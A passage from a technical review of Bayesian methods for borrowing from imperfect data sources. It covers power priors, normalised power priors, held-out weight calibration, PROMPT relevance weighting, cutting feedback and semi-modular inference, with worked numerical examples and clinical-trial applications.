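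The method's main demonstration is a straight-line fit. The true line has slope 1 and intercept 1, and two datasets have five points each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1.

| Fault in the first dataset | Evidence ratio, weights against no weights | Posterior with weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | Almost unchanged |
| Error bars five times too small | 21,000 | Wider, and contains the true line |
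| Points from a line with slope 0, intercept 1.5 | 11.6 | Two peaks, the higher near the faulty dataset |
| Points from a line with slope 0.7, intercept 0.7 | 5,900 | Two peaks, the higher near the correct dataset |

The weights work well when error bars are misreported. Without them, the posterior excludes the true line far beyond the 99% level. With them, the faulty dataset's weight, $n_k/\chi_k^2$, is about 0.12 at the peak. A perfect correction would be 0.04, but five points are too few to determine a noise level precisely. With systematic errors, the two peaks are a useful warning that the datasets conflict, but they don't identify the faulty one.

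Hobson and colleagues also applied the method to four sets of measurements of the cosmic microwave background. The evidence ratio was 0.05, or 20 to 1 against using weights, and the 68% intervals for the two cosmological parameters they examined were the same to two significant figures with and without weights. So weighting reduces precision little when the datasets agree.

### Why this method trusts source B

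In the running example, the same method moves the estimate the wrong way. With a sample variance of 1 in each source, $\chi_A^2 = 20 + 20(\theta-1)^2$ and $\chi_B^2 = 200 + 200(\theta-1.5)^2$. The posterior peaks at 1.461, slightly closer to B than the pooled value of 1.455. At the peak, the weights are 0.84 on A and 0.999 on B. The evidence ratio is about 0.03, so the test detects no conflict, although the averages differ by 2.1 standard errors.

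This happens because the noise interpretation of the weight compares the offset with the scatter of single measurements, and an offset of half a standard deviation is hard to detect that way. Even at $\theta = 1$, B's residuals are only 25% larger in mean square than the model predicts, which gives B a weight of 0.80. The best weight for an offset of 0.5 is $1/51$. More data from B would not help, because the weight would stay near 0.8 when it should fall in proportion to $1/n_B$. In the straight-line tests, the offsets reached several noise standard deviations, so they were visible in single points.

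The method also doesn't mark A as the target. The larger source pulls the fit towards itself, which leaves the smaller source with larger residuals. The same happens under any rule that trains one model on all the sources and discounts the source with the highest training loss. At the pooled estimate, A's mean squared residual is 1.21 and B's is 1.002, so such a rule would discount A, the target. These rules are safer when most of the data are sound and the faults are large.

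Outside the normal case, the constant can depend on $\theta$, which causes a further problem. For a coin, normalising over the data changes the probability of heads from $\theta$ to $\theta^w/(\theta^w+(1-\theta)^w)$. If 60% of tosses are heads and $w = 0.5$, the best-fitting $\theta$ is 0.69. The power was supposed to reduce confidence in an estimate of 0.6, but it moves the estimate instead. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) rejects this kind of normalisation as a general way to learn the power.

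### Normalising over the parameter

The *normalised power prior* leaves the target's likelihood alone and turns the powered source likelihood into a proper prior for $\theta$. With one source B and initial prior $\pi$,

$$\pi(\theta \mid w) = \frac{L_B(\theta)^w\,\pi(\theta)}{\int L_B(\theta)^w\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta}.$$

The learner puts a prior on $w$, usually a beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and updates both unknowns with the target's data. The factor that multiplies the prior density of $w$ is

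$$m(w) = \int L_A(\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid w)\,d\theta,$$

which is how well the discounted source predicted the target. Any constant in $L_B$ cancels, so it no longer matters whether the learner records the order of the successes.

For normal data with a flat initial prior, $m(w)$ depends only on the gap $g$ between the two averages. It is proportional to the density of $g$ under a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

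$$v(w) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_A} + \frac{\sigma^2}{w\,n_B}.$$

This is the random-offset model with the offset variance $\tau^2$ estimated from the gap. A small weight predicts a large gap, and a weight of 1 predicts a gap no larger than sampling error. The density is highest where $v(w) = g^2$. In the running example $g^2 = 0.25$, which gives $w = 0.025$, a borrowed sample size of 5 and an estimate of 1.10. This estimate is close to the 1.08 obtained with a known offset of 0.5.

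Part of this accuracy is luck, because the observed gap happened to equal the assumed offset. The gap varies across repeated samples, with a standard error of 0.235. The next table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimate when the learner always uses the weight that maximises $m(w)$, capped at 1.

| True offset of B | A alone | Full weight | Best weight, offset known | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
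| 0 | 0.224 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.140 |
| 0.25 | 0.224 | 0.237 | 0.169 | 0.215 |
| 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.460 | 0.204 | 0.268 |
| 1 | 0.224 | 0.912 | 0.218 | 0.243 |

The estimated weight achieves about half of the possible gain when B is unbiased, and it avoids most of the harm of giving B full weight when the offset is large. But at offsets of about 0.3 or more, it is worse than ignoring B. The worst cases are offsets of around two standard errors, which are large enough to do harm but hard to distinguish from chance.

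A fully Bayesian learner averages over $w$ instead of picking one value. With a uniform prior, the weight in the running example has a posterior mean of 0.42, compared with 0.5 before the target's data are observed. The posterior density peaks at 0.025 but has a long, fairly flat tail up to 1. The resulting posterior for $\theta$ has mean 1.35 and standard deviation 0.16. The data constrain the weight only weakly, so how much the learner borrows depends largely on the prior for $w$.

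### Why more data do not settle the weight

Reznik cites two proofs that larger samples don't bring the weight close to 1 for a good source and close to the best value for a bad one. Pawel, Aust and Held proved in 2023 that normalised power priors always discount the source. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues proved for generalised linear models, a class that includes linear and logistic regression, that the posterior of the weight collapses to zero if the two populations differ at all. They also proved that it does not converge to 1 when the populations are identical.

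The normal example shows why. Suppose both averages are exactly equal, so $g = 0$. With a uniform prior, the posterior density of the weight is then proportional to

$$v(w)^{-1/2} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{w}{1 + w\,n_B/n_A}},$$

which depends on the ratio of the sample sizes and not on their total. With ten times as many measurements in B as in A, the mean weight is 0.53 however much data both sources collect. If the target sample grows while B stays the same size, the mean rises to 0.6 and no further.

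Every measurement in B has the same offset, so the learner has only one draw from the distribution of offsets. With more data from B, the learner can estimate that draw more accurately, but a single draw gives little information about the distribution's variance, even if the draw is exactly zero.

If the averages stay at 1.0 and 1.5 while the samples grow, the weight does collapse:

| Measurements in A and B | Most probable weight | Mean weight | Mean borrowed sample size |
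|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 200 | 0.025 | 0.42 | 85 |
| 200 and 2,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0075 | 15 |
| 2,000 and 20,000 | 0.00020 | 0.0006 | 12 |

Reznik replies to the degeneracy results that this collapse is partly correct, because the best weight also goes to zero. The example supports this. As the best weight goes to zero, the borrowed sample size $E = w\,n_B$ that it implies settles at 4. In the limit, the density of $E$ is proportional to $\sqrt{E}\,\exp\{-E\delta^2/2\sigma^2\}$ for an offset $\delta$. This density peaks at the best value, $\sigma^2/\delta^2 = 4$, but its mean is $3\sigma^2/\delta^2 = 12$, so a learner who fixed the weight at its posterior mean would borrow three times the best amount.

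Reznik accepts that failing to reach full weight is a real loss. By the earlier formula for the loss from a wrong weight, giving a matching source a weight of 0.53 loses 0.08 nats per parameter. In a model with one parameter, this is small and much less than the loss from giving full weight to a badly mismatched source, so underweighting a matching source is usually acceptable. A larger concern is that, for the moderate sample in the first row of the table, the posterior mean of the weight is about 20 times the best value.

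### Several sources, and the cost of the constant

Outside simple models the learner has to compute the normalising constant numerically for every weight. The procedure of Alt and colleagues has four steps:

1. Choose a grid of weights between 0 and 1.
2. For each historical dataset and each weight on the grid, draw samples from the power prior and use them to estimate the constant.
3. Smooth the estimates into a curve for each dataset.
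4. Sample $\theta$ and the weights together, reading the constants off the curves.

With five datasets and a grid of 20 weights, this takes 100 preliminary sampling runs. A faster version replaces each power prior with a normal distribution, whose normalising constant has a known formula. Alt and colleagues warn that this version may give overconfident results if the normal approximation is poor.

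Their formula for several datasets normalises each one separately and multiplies the results. For normal data, the product of two normalised power priors integrates over $\theta$ to the density of the gap between the two historical averages, rather than to one. As a side effect, historical sources that agree with each other get larger weights before the learner uses the target data.

Suppose sources B and C each have 200 measurements averaging 1.5, while A's 20 average 1.0. If the learner normalises the whole prior at once, A's data favour weights of 0.025 on B and C over full weights by 2.8 to 1. If the learner normalises the sources separately, the comparison favours full weights by 2.3 to 1. Favouring full weights is reasonable if the sources' offsets are independent, because two independent errors are unlikely to coincide. It is risky if B and C share a faulty instrument, because their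 shared bias counts as evidence that they are reliable.

A hierarchical model avoids the constant by giving every dataset its own parameters. Alt and colleagues fit such a model to two trials of the HIV drug zidovudine, an older one with 822 patients and a newer one with 183. The newer trial alone gives a 95% interval of $-1.58$ to 1.32 for the drug's effect on the log odds of disease progression or death. Borrowing from the older trial narrows the interval to $-1.50$ to 0.23. The analyst still has to choose a prior for how much the trials differ, and they note that this prior cannot be vague unless there are about ten or more historical datasets. As with the power prior, the information about heterogeneity comes from the number of sources.

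### Variants of the power prior

*Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* counts 218 borrowing methods in 159 papers. Of the 184 Bayesian methods, 164 adapt the amount of borrowing to the agreement between source and target, and only 20 use weights fixed in advance.

*Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* (Kimura and Bondell, 2025) surveys several priors related to the power prior. Some analysts set the weight from a distance between the historical and current datasets and cap the prior's effective sample size. Others discount only some of the parameters, or rescale the parameters first when the studies measured different kinds of outcome.

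Kimura and Bondell also propose a generalisation of their own. It starts from the fact that the ordinary power-prior posterior minimises

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_1),$$

where $p_0$ is the posterior that ignores the source and $p_1$ the one that gives it full weight. Replacing the KL divergence by a family of divergences with a tuning constant $z$ leads to the prior

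$$\pi_z(\theta) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\left\{(1-w) + w\,L_B(\theta)^z\right\}^{1/z}.$$

As $z$ approaches 0, this prior becomes the power prior. At $z = 1$, it is a mixture of the initial prior and one that uses the source in full, so a conflict can appear as two peaks.

As written, however, the formula brings back the normalisation problem, because it contains the raw likelihood. For the trial with 60 successes recorded in order, $L_B$ is at most $6 \times 10^{-30}$. With $w = 0.5$ and $z = 1$, the term for the historical data is negligible next to the 0.5 for the initial prior, so the trial has practically no effect. Normalising $p_0$ and $p_1$ before combining them would remove the problem.

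### Borrowing in two clinical trials

The choice of method can matter more than the data. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) applies eight adaptive methods to two trials. It measures borrowing as the effective sample size of the posterior for the control group minus the number of control patients in the current trial.

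The first example is a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. One of the six control patients responded, compared with 14 of the 23 treated patients. Eight earlier trials supplied another 513 control patients, of whom 25% responded. All eight methods found a positive treatment effect with broadly similar 95% intervals, but the amount borrowed from the earlier trials ranged from 27 to 269 patients.

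One of the eight methods was a power prior with a separate random weight for each earlier trial. The posterior means of all the weights stayed close to 0.5, the centre of their prior. Data from six control patients contain too little information to move them, much as A's 20 measurements barely moved the weight on B. Three other methods did give less support to one trial, in which only 9 of 78 control patients had responded. One of these methods, the *multisource exchangeability model*, uses every possible division of the sources into those that share the target's parameter and those that don't. Eight sources give 256 such patterns. The model averages the posteriors from all the patterns, weighting each by the pattern's posterior probability. Each pattern gives a source either full or zero weight, but the average behaves like a partial weight on each source.

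The second example is an Alzheimer's trial with 55 control patients, whose scores on a test of cognitive impairment worsened by 4.8 points on average. Five earlier trials supplied another 709 control patients. Their scores worsened by an average of 8.7 and 8.0 points in two of those trials, and by between 4.4 and 6.1 points in the other three.

The estimated weights became more informative with more target data and larger gaps. The power prior gave lower weights to the two discrepant trials than to the two closest ones. Methods that sort the trials into clusters borrowed almost nothing from the discrepant pair and heavily from the other three. Total borrowing still ranged from 9 to 259 patients, depending on the method. Ohigashi and colleagues recommend reporting the amount borrowed from each source as well as the treatment effect. A high weight could also reflect weak data or the prior,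 so they advise against treating it as proof that the populations are comparable.

### Choosing weights by held-out prediction

A more direct approach is to choose the weights that best predict data from the target. Lee and colleagues build a posterior from training data for each candidate power, then score it on calibration data $y_1,\dots,y_J$ that they held back. They turn the score into a posterior for the power by treating the predicted probability of the calibration data as a likelihood. There are two versions of it, where $p_w(\cdot \mid x)$ is the prediction from a posterior with power $w$:

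- the *pooled* score predicts all the calibration data jointly, $\log p_w(y_1,\dots,y_J \mid x)$;
- the *product* score predicts them one at a time without updating in between, $\sum_j \log p_w(y_j \mid x)$.

The normalised power prior is a case of the pooled score, with the source as training data and the target as calibration data, which gives another way to understand the degeneracy. Lee and colleagues prove that as $J$ grows, the pooled posterior for the power converges to a spread-out distribution. In this limit the calibration data determine the best-fitting $\theta$ exactly, but that is only one value against which to test the prediction made with each power. The product posterior concentrates under their regularity conditions, with a width proportional to $1/\sqrt J$, because each observation is a separate test of the prediction.

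In the running example, a learner who predicts A's measurements from B alone uses a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance $1 + 1/(200w)$. The product score is highest when this variance equals 1.25, the mean squared distance of A's measurements from 1.5. This happens at $w = 0.02$, very close to the best weight of $1/51$.

With 20 measurements, however, that weight scores only 0.26 nats better than full weight, so the data hardly distinguish them. With 2,000 measurements from A and the same averages, the product score is 11 nats better at 0.02 than at 0.06, while the pooled score is only 0.4 nats better. But with that much target data, the weight on B hardly matters. Any method that learns a source's weight from target data alone has this limitation.

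Another weakness of the product score is that the best power can be infinite if the model assumes too much noise and the training estimate happens to be close to the truth. The learner would then ignore the prior and all uncertainty about $\theta$. Lee and colleagues constructed a simple example of this, although it did not occur in their main experiments.

In one of those experiments, Lee and colleagues weighted a suspect source. Each simulated series had six steps per block, with the hidden state known at two steps and missing at the other four. The model assumed one noise level throughout, but in two of the three settings the noise was lower at the steps with missing states. The researchers generated 100 datasets, each with 10 blocks for training and 50 for calibration, and estimated a power between 0 and 1 for the suspect observations. When the noise levels differed, the model generally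 predicted new data better with the estimated powers than with full or no weight on those observations. When the noise levels were equal, full weight was better. The calibration set was five times the size of the training set, and a hospital with only 20 records could not set aside that much data.

A small clean set gives much noisier weights. Suppose the true mean is 1.0 and B's average is fixed at 1.5. The learner splits A's 20 measurements in half, combines one half with B, and picks the weight whose estimate is closest to the average of the other half. If the held-out average is below the training average and B's average is above it, moving towards B makes the prediction worse, so the chosen weight is 0. This happens about 45% of the time. If the training half averages 0.8 and the held-out half 1.2, the chosen weight is 0.067, more than three times the best value. Repeating the split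 and averaging the results would reduce this noise, but the learner would still have only 20 measurements from A.

### Choosing one power for all the data

Lee and colleagues also test their method on real text, where one power applies to a single dataset. The task is to sort occurrences of an ambiguous word such as "bug" by meaning, using the surrounding words. The model wrongly treats those words as unordered, so full weight makes it overconfident. On all ten datasets, which cover six words, the best power gave more accurate probabilities for the true meanings than full weight.

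| Dataset | Error at full weight | Lowest error | Power with lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank", first subset | 0.135 | 0.118 | 0.2 |
| "chair" | 0.140 | 0.120 | 0.2 |
| "gay" | 0.343 | 0.282 | 0.4 |
| "mouse" | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.3 |
| "bug" | 0.300 | 0.265 | 0.4 |

The errors are Brier scores, which run from 0 for perfect predictions to 2. The method does not always find the best power. For "bug" it chose 0.3, which gives an error of 0.330, higher than at full weight. The calibration score measures how well the model predicts words, and the best power for predicting words need not be the best for identifying meanings. The method gave lower errors than an earlier method on four datasets, higher on four, and tied on two. The earlier method chose the power by checking the model's predictions against the data.

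Wu and Martin compare four other rules for setting a single power, each with a different aim. The rules are easiest to tell apart when a source's noise has a standard deviation of 2 but the model assumes 1. In that case, a power of $1/4$ gives intervals of the right width.

- *SafeBayes* predicts each observation from the earlier ones and minimises the expected loss of parameter values drawn from the posterior. With a flat prior it chooses a power of 1, because a narrower posterior always lowers this loss.
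- A rule that matches the expected information gain to that of a correct model gives 0.63 if the prior is centred on the true mean with standard deviation 1, and approaches 1 for wider priors.
- A rule that matches the posterior to a bootstrap distribution gives $1/4$.
- The *generalised posterior calibration* algorithm resamples the data and adjusts the power until 95% credible regions contain the original estimate in 95% of the resamples. For a large source, it also gives about $1/4$.

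Wu and Martin find in simulations that the calibration algorithm, which is designed to achieve the nominal coverage, tends to come closest to it. This is a good reason to prefer it for reliable intervals, though not necessarily for good predictions.

None of these four rules can replace a comparison with the target. Applying them to B alone can reveal that its measurements scatter more than the model predicts, as normalising over the data does, but not that every measurement is half a unit too high, because resampling B's data reproduces the offset. The rules are better suited to setting the overall strength $\lambda$ once the learner has chosen the relative weights by other means.

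## Sources that share only some of the target's parameters

A single weight discounts a source's evidence about every parameter equally. But a clinic in another city may provide good evidence about a drug's effect even if its quality of care is very different from the target's. Let $\theta$ now stand for a parameter that all the sources share, such as the drug's effect, and $\psi$ for a local parameter that differs between them, such as the effect of each clinic's care.

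### Two effects that are hard to separate

Suppose a patient's outcome is $y = \theta x_1 + \psi x_2 + \varepsilon$, where $x_1$ is the dose, $x_2$ is the amount of nursing care, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has standard deviation 1. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.9 in both clinics, because sicker patients get more of each. Source A has 20 patients from the target clinic and source B has 200 from elsewhere. The drug works equally well in both places, but $\psi$ is one unit higher in B. With flat priors, the root-mean-square errors are:

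| Use of B | Error in $\theta$ | Error in the target's $\psi$ | Error in predicted mean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.316 |
| Weight 1 | 0.155 | 0.922 | 0.914 |
| Weight 1/101 | 0.467 | 0.476 | 0.302 |
| Weight 1, with its own $\psi$ | 0.155 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

The best weight for estimating the drug's effect is 1. The earlier formula, with $D = 0.5$ and two parameters, gives 1/101 as the best weight for predicting outcomes, but that weight discards nearly all of B's information about the drug. Giving B its own $\psi$ avoids the conflict. It also improves the estimate of the target's $\psi$, because knowing the drug's effect makes the effect of the care easier to estimate.

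At weight 1, the estimate of $\theta$ is unbiased only because the two clinics have the same correlation between dose and care. If dose and care were uncorrelated in A, pooling would bias the estimate by 0.225. Its error would then be 0.25, compared with 0.22 from A alone.

A separate $\psi$ for each source is therefore the natural solution, but the learner must know which observations belong together, and each source must contain enough variation to separate the two effects. If a source lacks that variation, the answer depends on the prior for $\psi$.

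### Negative transfer as a loss of information

In an extreme case, every patient in B gets the same dose and the same care, so the data can identify only the sum $\theta + \psi$. If $\psi$ is large but the learner's prior favours small values, the learner will attribute the high outcomes to the drug. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* that this kind of error can be arbitrarily large in a linear model with normal priors.

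Sloman and colleagues use the same analysis to define negative transfer. Let $P_*$ be the true distribution of the source data $d$, and $\theta^*$ the true shared parameter. The *information gain* is

$$\mathrm{IG} = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim P_*}\left[\log\frac{p(\theta^*\mid d)}{\pi(\theta^*)}\right].$$

$\mathrm{IG}$ is positive if the data raise the learner's log density at the true value on average. Negative transfer means $\mathrm{IG} \le 0$.

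This can conflict with the usual sense of doing worse on the target, which *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) measures as a difference in risk. At weight 1 in the table, B is informative about $\theta$ but almost triples the error in predicted outcomes.

By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of posterior to prior at $\theta^*$ is $p(d\mid\theta^*)/m(d)$, where $m$ is the learner's prediction for the source data before seeing them. Here $p(d\mid\theta^*)$ averages over the learner's prior for the sources' local parameters. Comparing both densities with the true one gives

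$$\mathrm{IG} = \mathrm{KL}(P_*\,\|\,m) - \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_*\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\theta^*)\big).$$

$\Delta$ is the misspecification of the likelihood. It measures how badly the learner would predict the source data even if it were given the true $\theta$.

Now suppose $\theta$ has a finite list of possible values, and let $a$ be the prior probability of all the wrong ones. Then $m = (1-a)\,p(\cdot\mid\theta^*) + a\,m_{\text{wrong}}$, where $m_{\text{wrong}}$ is the learner's prediction given that $\theta \neq \theta^*$. The logarithm is concave, so $\log m \ge (1-a)\log p(\cdot\mid\theta^*) + a\log m_{\text{wrong}}$, and therefore

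$$\mathrm{IG} \le a\,(b - \Delta), \qquad b = \mathrm{KL}(P_*\,\|\,m_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Sloman and colleagues write this bound as $A(B-\Delta)$. For a continuous $\theta$, they replace the single true value with a small neighbourhood and assume the likelihood is smooth enough there.

### What the bound proves

Suppose the drug lowers the outcome by 1, but the learner assigns probability 0.5 to that effect and 0.5 to an increase of 1. Source B has 200 patients and reveals only $\theta+\psi$. The learner's prior for B's $\psi$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All figures except those in the first column are in nats.

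| True $\psi$ in B | $\Delta$ | $b$ | Upper bound on gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.15 | 4.14 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 0 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 4.14 | 2.15 | −1.00 | −1.43 |
| 3 | 6.63 | 2.65 | −1.99 | −3.31 |

Once $\Delta$ exceeds $b$, the learner must lose information on average, but a smaller $\Delta$ does not guarantee a gain. If no patient in the source received the drug, the learner gains no information about its effect, however accurate the likelihood is. A small $\Delta$ does limit the harm, because the KL divergence in the exact formula cannot be negative and so the loss is never more than $\Delta$.

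The size of $\Delta$ means little without $b$. In the first row, the prior for $\psi$ is centred on the truth, but $\Delta$ is still 2.15 nats because the learner did not know $\psi$ in advance. The same amount appears in $b$ and cancels. In the theorem, $a$ and $b$ are constants in the sense that $\Delta$ does not appear in them, but a change in the true $\psi$ changes both $b$ and $\Delta$.

### PROMPT

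The obvious remedy is a better prior for the sources' local parameters. Sloman and colleagues propose PROMPT (proxy-informed robust method for probabilistic transfer learning), which does not need one. The learner also does not need outcomes from the target or knowledge of which observations share a local parameter. From here on, an unqualified $\psi$ means the target's local parameter.

1. **Learn $\psi$ from indirect evidence.** The evidence $z$ might be an expert's opinion of care in the target hospital, or the hospital's funding. The learner computes $p(\psi\mid z) \propto p(z\mid\psi)\,\pi(\psi)$. The method assumes that $z$ does not depend on $\theta$.
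2. **Give each source observation a relevance weight.** The weight $w_i(\psi)$ should be high if observation $d_i$ would have been likely with a local parameter of $\psi$. The true $\theta$ is unknown, so one option is to average over the prior, $w_i(\psi) \propto \int p(d_i\mid\theta,\psi)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$. The learner can then replace $\pi(\theta)$ with the resulting posterior, recompute the weights, and repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
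3. **Combine the two** and average over the result to predict the target:

$$p_w(\theta,\psi\mid d,z) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta,\psi)\,p(z\mid\psi)\prod_i p(d_i\mid\theta,\psi)^{w_i(\psi)} .$$

PROMPT thus treats every source observation as if it came from the target, but discounts those that look out of place there.

Refinement matters because the first weights favour observations that agree with the prior for $\theta$. Suppose 75 observations share the target's local parameter, which is known to be 0, so that $y_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i$ and every observation should have a weight of 1. The true $\theta$ is 3, and the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the largest possible weight is 1, the first posterior mean is typically about 1.86. Three rounds of refinement raise it successively to 2.39, 2.64 and 2.77, while ordinary Bayes gives 2.96.

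Sloman and colleagues do not establish when the refinement converges. They also warn that the weights can favour the wrong observations if the direction of $\psi$'s effect depends on $\theta$.

The paper does not discuss another difficulty. The weights depend on $\psi$, and the formula in step 3 uses the raw likelihood, so the units of measurement affect the posterior for $\psi$, as they did when the learner tried to estimate a weight from the raw likelihood. With noise of standard deviation 1, an observation that fits perfectly at weight 1 contributes $-0.92$ to the log likelihood, and an observation with weight 0 contributes nothing. With 75 observations, a value of $\psi$ that makes all of them irrelevant therefore has an advantage of at least 69 nats over one that gives them all full weight, before accounting for the prior and $z$. Normalising over $\theta$ separately at each $\psi$ would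 remove this advantage, but the learner would then estimate $\psi$ from $z$ alone.

### Where PROMPT's misspecification comes from

Let $\ell_i = -\log p(d_i\mid\theta^*,\psi)$ be the misfit of observation $i$ when $\psi$ is the local parameter. The misspecification of the weighted likelihood is the expected value of $\sum_i w_i\ell_i$ minus the entropy $H(P_*)$ of the source data. A sum of products equals the total weight times the average misfit, plus $n$ times the covariance between the two, where $n$ is the number of source observations. So

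$$\Delta_w = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\,\frac1n\sum_i \ell_i\Big] - n\rho - H(P_*),$$

where $\rho$ is the expected covariance between the weights and the log likelihoods. Sloman and colleagues call $\rho$ the *fidelity* of the weights. (Their printed formula lacks the factor $1/n$, which their definition of $\rho$ requires.)

High fidelity lowers $\Delta_w$, but so does reducing all the weights. If all the weights are 0, the learner ignores the source and gains nothing from it, yet $\Delta_w$ falls to $-H(P_*)$, or about $-106$ nats for 75 normal observations with standard deviation 1. Unlike a true KL divergence, $\Delta_w$ can be negative because a powered likelihood is not a probability distribution over data.

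The paper's bound for PROMPT has the same form as before, $\mathrm{IG} \le a(c-\Delta_w)$, and $c$ also changes with the weights. Upper bounds on the gains of PROMPT and ordinary Bayes cannot show which learner gains more, so the case for PROMPT depends on the paper's experiments.

The decomposition does not contain $z$, so Sloman and colleagues conclude that protection against negative transfer does not depend on how accurate the indirect evidence is, although their proof assumes that $z$ narrows down $\psi$ somewhat. Poor evidence about $\psi$ can still lead to poor predictions for the target.

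### Regression simulations and smoking data

The simulations use the regression model from the start of this section, with a true drug effect of $-1$ and standard normal priors. Each run generates 100 data points, of which 75 serve as source data. A simulated expert rates the other 25, which are hypothetical outcomes, from 0 to 7 for how typical they are of the target. Sloman and colleagues ran 50 simulations per setting and compared the information gains of PROMPT and ordinary Bayes.

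PROMPT generally gained more when the two inputs were strongly related and many source observations resembled the target. These conditions made the ordinary learner's prior for the local parameters wrong. PROMPT tended to keep this advantage when some of the expert's ratings were reversed. It had no advantage when the inputs were unrelated, or when the ordinary learner's prior represented all the sources well. In further simulations with smooth random curves, the methods also performed about equally when source data were sparse.

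The real data come from 24 studies of four treatments to help people stop smoking. Each study in turn was the target, with the other 23 as sources. The true treatment effects are unknown, so the paper compares the probabilities that the two methods gave to the held-out results. PROMPT did better in most cases, even though the ordinary learner used information about which results came from the same study. On some studies PROMPT did much worse, and the paper leaves the explanation to future work. PROMPT's advantage shrank as the indirect evidence became more precise, because the ordinary learner made better use of that evidence.

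This comparison provides little evidence for relevance weights. The weight printed in the paper is a logistic function of $n\,p(d_i)/p(d)$, where the treatment effects are set to zero and $p(d)$ is the joint probability of all the source data. Since probabilities of counts never exceed 1, this ratio is at least $n$, and every weight is practically 1. The two learners also used different models. PROMPT had one intercept for all studies, while ordinary Bayes had a separate effect for each study. According to the paper, this choice accounts for most of the difference in how they respond to indirect evidence. The indirect evidence was simulated from a model fitted to all 24 studies, including the one held out.

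### Cutting feedback

A learner who has at least one trustworthy source for $\theta$ can use a simpler method. Suppose A's data $x_A$ depend only on $\theta$, while B's data $x_B$ depend on $\theta$ and on B's own local parameter, now written $\psi$. The ordinary posterior for $\theta$ is

$$p(\theta\mid x_A,x_B) \;\propto\; p(\theta\mid x_A)\int p(x_B\mid\theta,\psi)\,\pi(\psi\mid\theta)\,d\psi .$$

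If the model for B is wrong, the integral carries the error into $\theta$. *Cutting feedback* drops the integral, as *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) explains, and leaves the *cut posterior*

$$p_{\text{cut}}(\theta,\psi\mid x_A,x_B) = p(\theta\mid x_A)\,p(\psi\mid\theta,x_B).$$

In the cut posterior, B has no influence on $\theta$ but keeps its full weight for $\psi$, and uncertainty about $\theta$ carries over to $\psi$. In the running example, if B's average of 1.5 is treated as a measurement of $\theta+\psi$ and $\psi$ has a flat prior, the cut posterior gives $\theta = 1.0$ with standard deviation 0.224, and $\psi = 0.5$ with standard deviation 0.235. Ordinary Bayes gives the same answer, because B provides no information about $\theta$ when the prior on its offset $\psi$ is flat. Cutting changes the result only when the prior or model for $\psi$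 would otherwise let B influence $\theta$.

Cutting requires the learner to know which data are suspect. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (Frazier and Nott, 2022) extends cutting to general losses, so the learner can keep the ordinary likelihood for the trusted source and choose a different loss, with its own scale, for the suspect one. If no source is trustworthy for $\theta$, cutting leaves only the prior, whereas the learner can still use PROMPT to learn from observations that seem relevant.

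### Between a full and a cut update

A complete cut discards whatever B could have taught about $\theta$. Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, propose a compromise with two stages. The learner first estimates $\theta$ with B's likelihood raised to a power $w$, using a temporary copy $\psi'$ of the local parameter:

$$p_w(\theta,\psi'\mid x_A,x_B) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta,\psi')\,p(x_A\mid\theta)\,p(x_B\mid\theta,\psi')^{w}.$$

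The learner then discards $\psi'$ and estimates $\psi$ from $p(\psi\mid\theta,x_B)$. In effect, B has weight $w$ for the shared parameter $\theta$ and weight 1 for its own parameter $\psi$. Setting $w=0$ gives the cut posterior, and $w=1$ gives ordinary Bayes.

Their simulation has 25 reliable measurements of $\theta$ with noise of standard deviation 2, and 50 measurements with noise of standard deviation 1 and an offset $\psi$ of 1. The learner is too optimistic about the offset and gives it a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Exact calculation for this design gives:

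| Method | Root-mean-square error in $\theta$ | Average estimate of the offset (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 0.452 | 0.58 |
| Cut | 0.400 | 0.93 |
| Power of 0.026 in one stage | 0.372 | 0.21 |
| Power of 0.026, then second stage | 0.372 | 0.80 |

A power of 0.026 is best for estimating $\theta$, but on its own it discounts the evidence about the offset so heavily that the offset's estimate stays near its prior mean. The second stage corrects most of this error without changing the estimate of $\theta$.

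Carmona and Nicholls simulated 1,000 datasets, and the power that gave the best predictions was strictly between 0 and 1 in 36% of them. With the best power for each dataset, the estimate of $\theta$ was closer to the truth than the cut estimate in 46% of datasets, the same in 53.8% and worse in 0.2%. These figures are optimistic because Carmona and Nicholls knew the true distribution and could use it to calculate how good the predictions were.

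If only $\theta$ matters, the second stage is unnecessary. *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood* (Lin and Tarp, 2023) estimates a treatment effect by adding observational data to a randomised trial, with the observational likelihood raised to a single power chosen for predictive accuracy. In simulations, this increased statistical power while coverage stayed close to nominal.

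Lee and colleagues describe a variant that averages over $\psi$ before applying the power. The same power has different effects in the two versions. In the simulation above, applying a power of 0.265 after averaging gives the same posterior for $\theta$ as applying a power of 0.026 before. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) applies semi-modular inference to copula models, which describe each variable separately and then their dependence.

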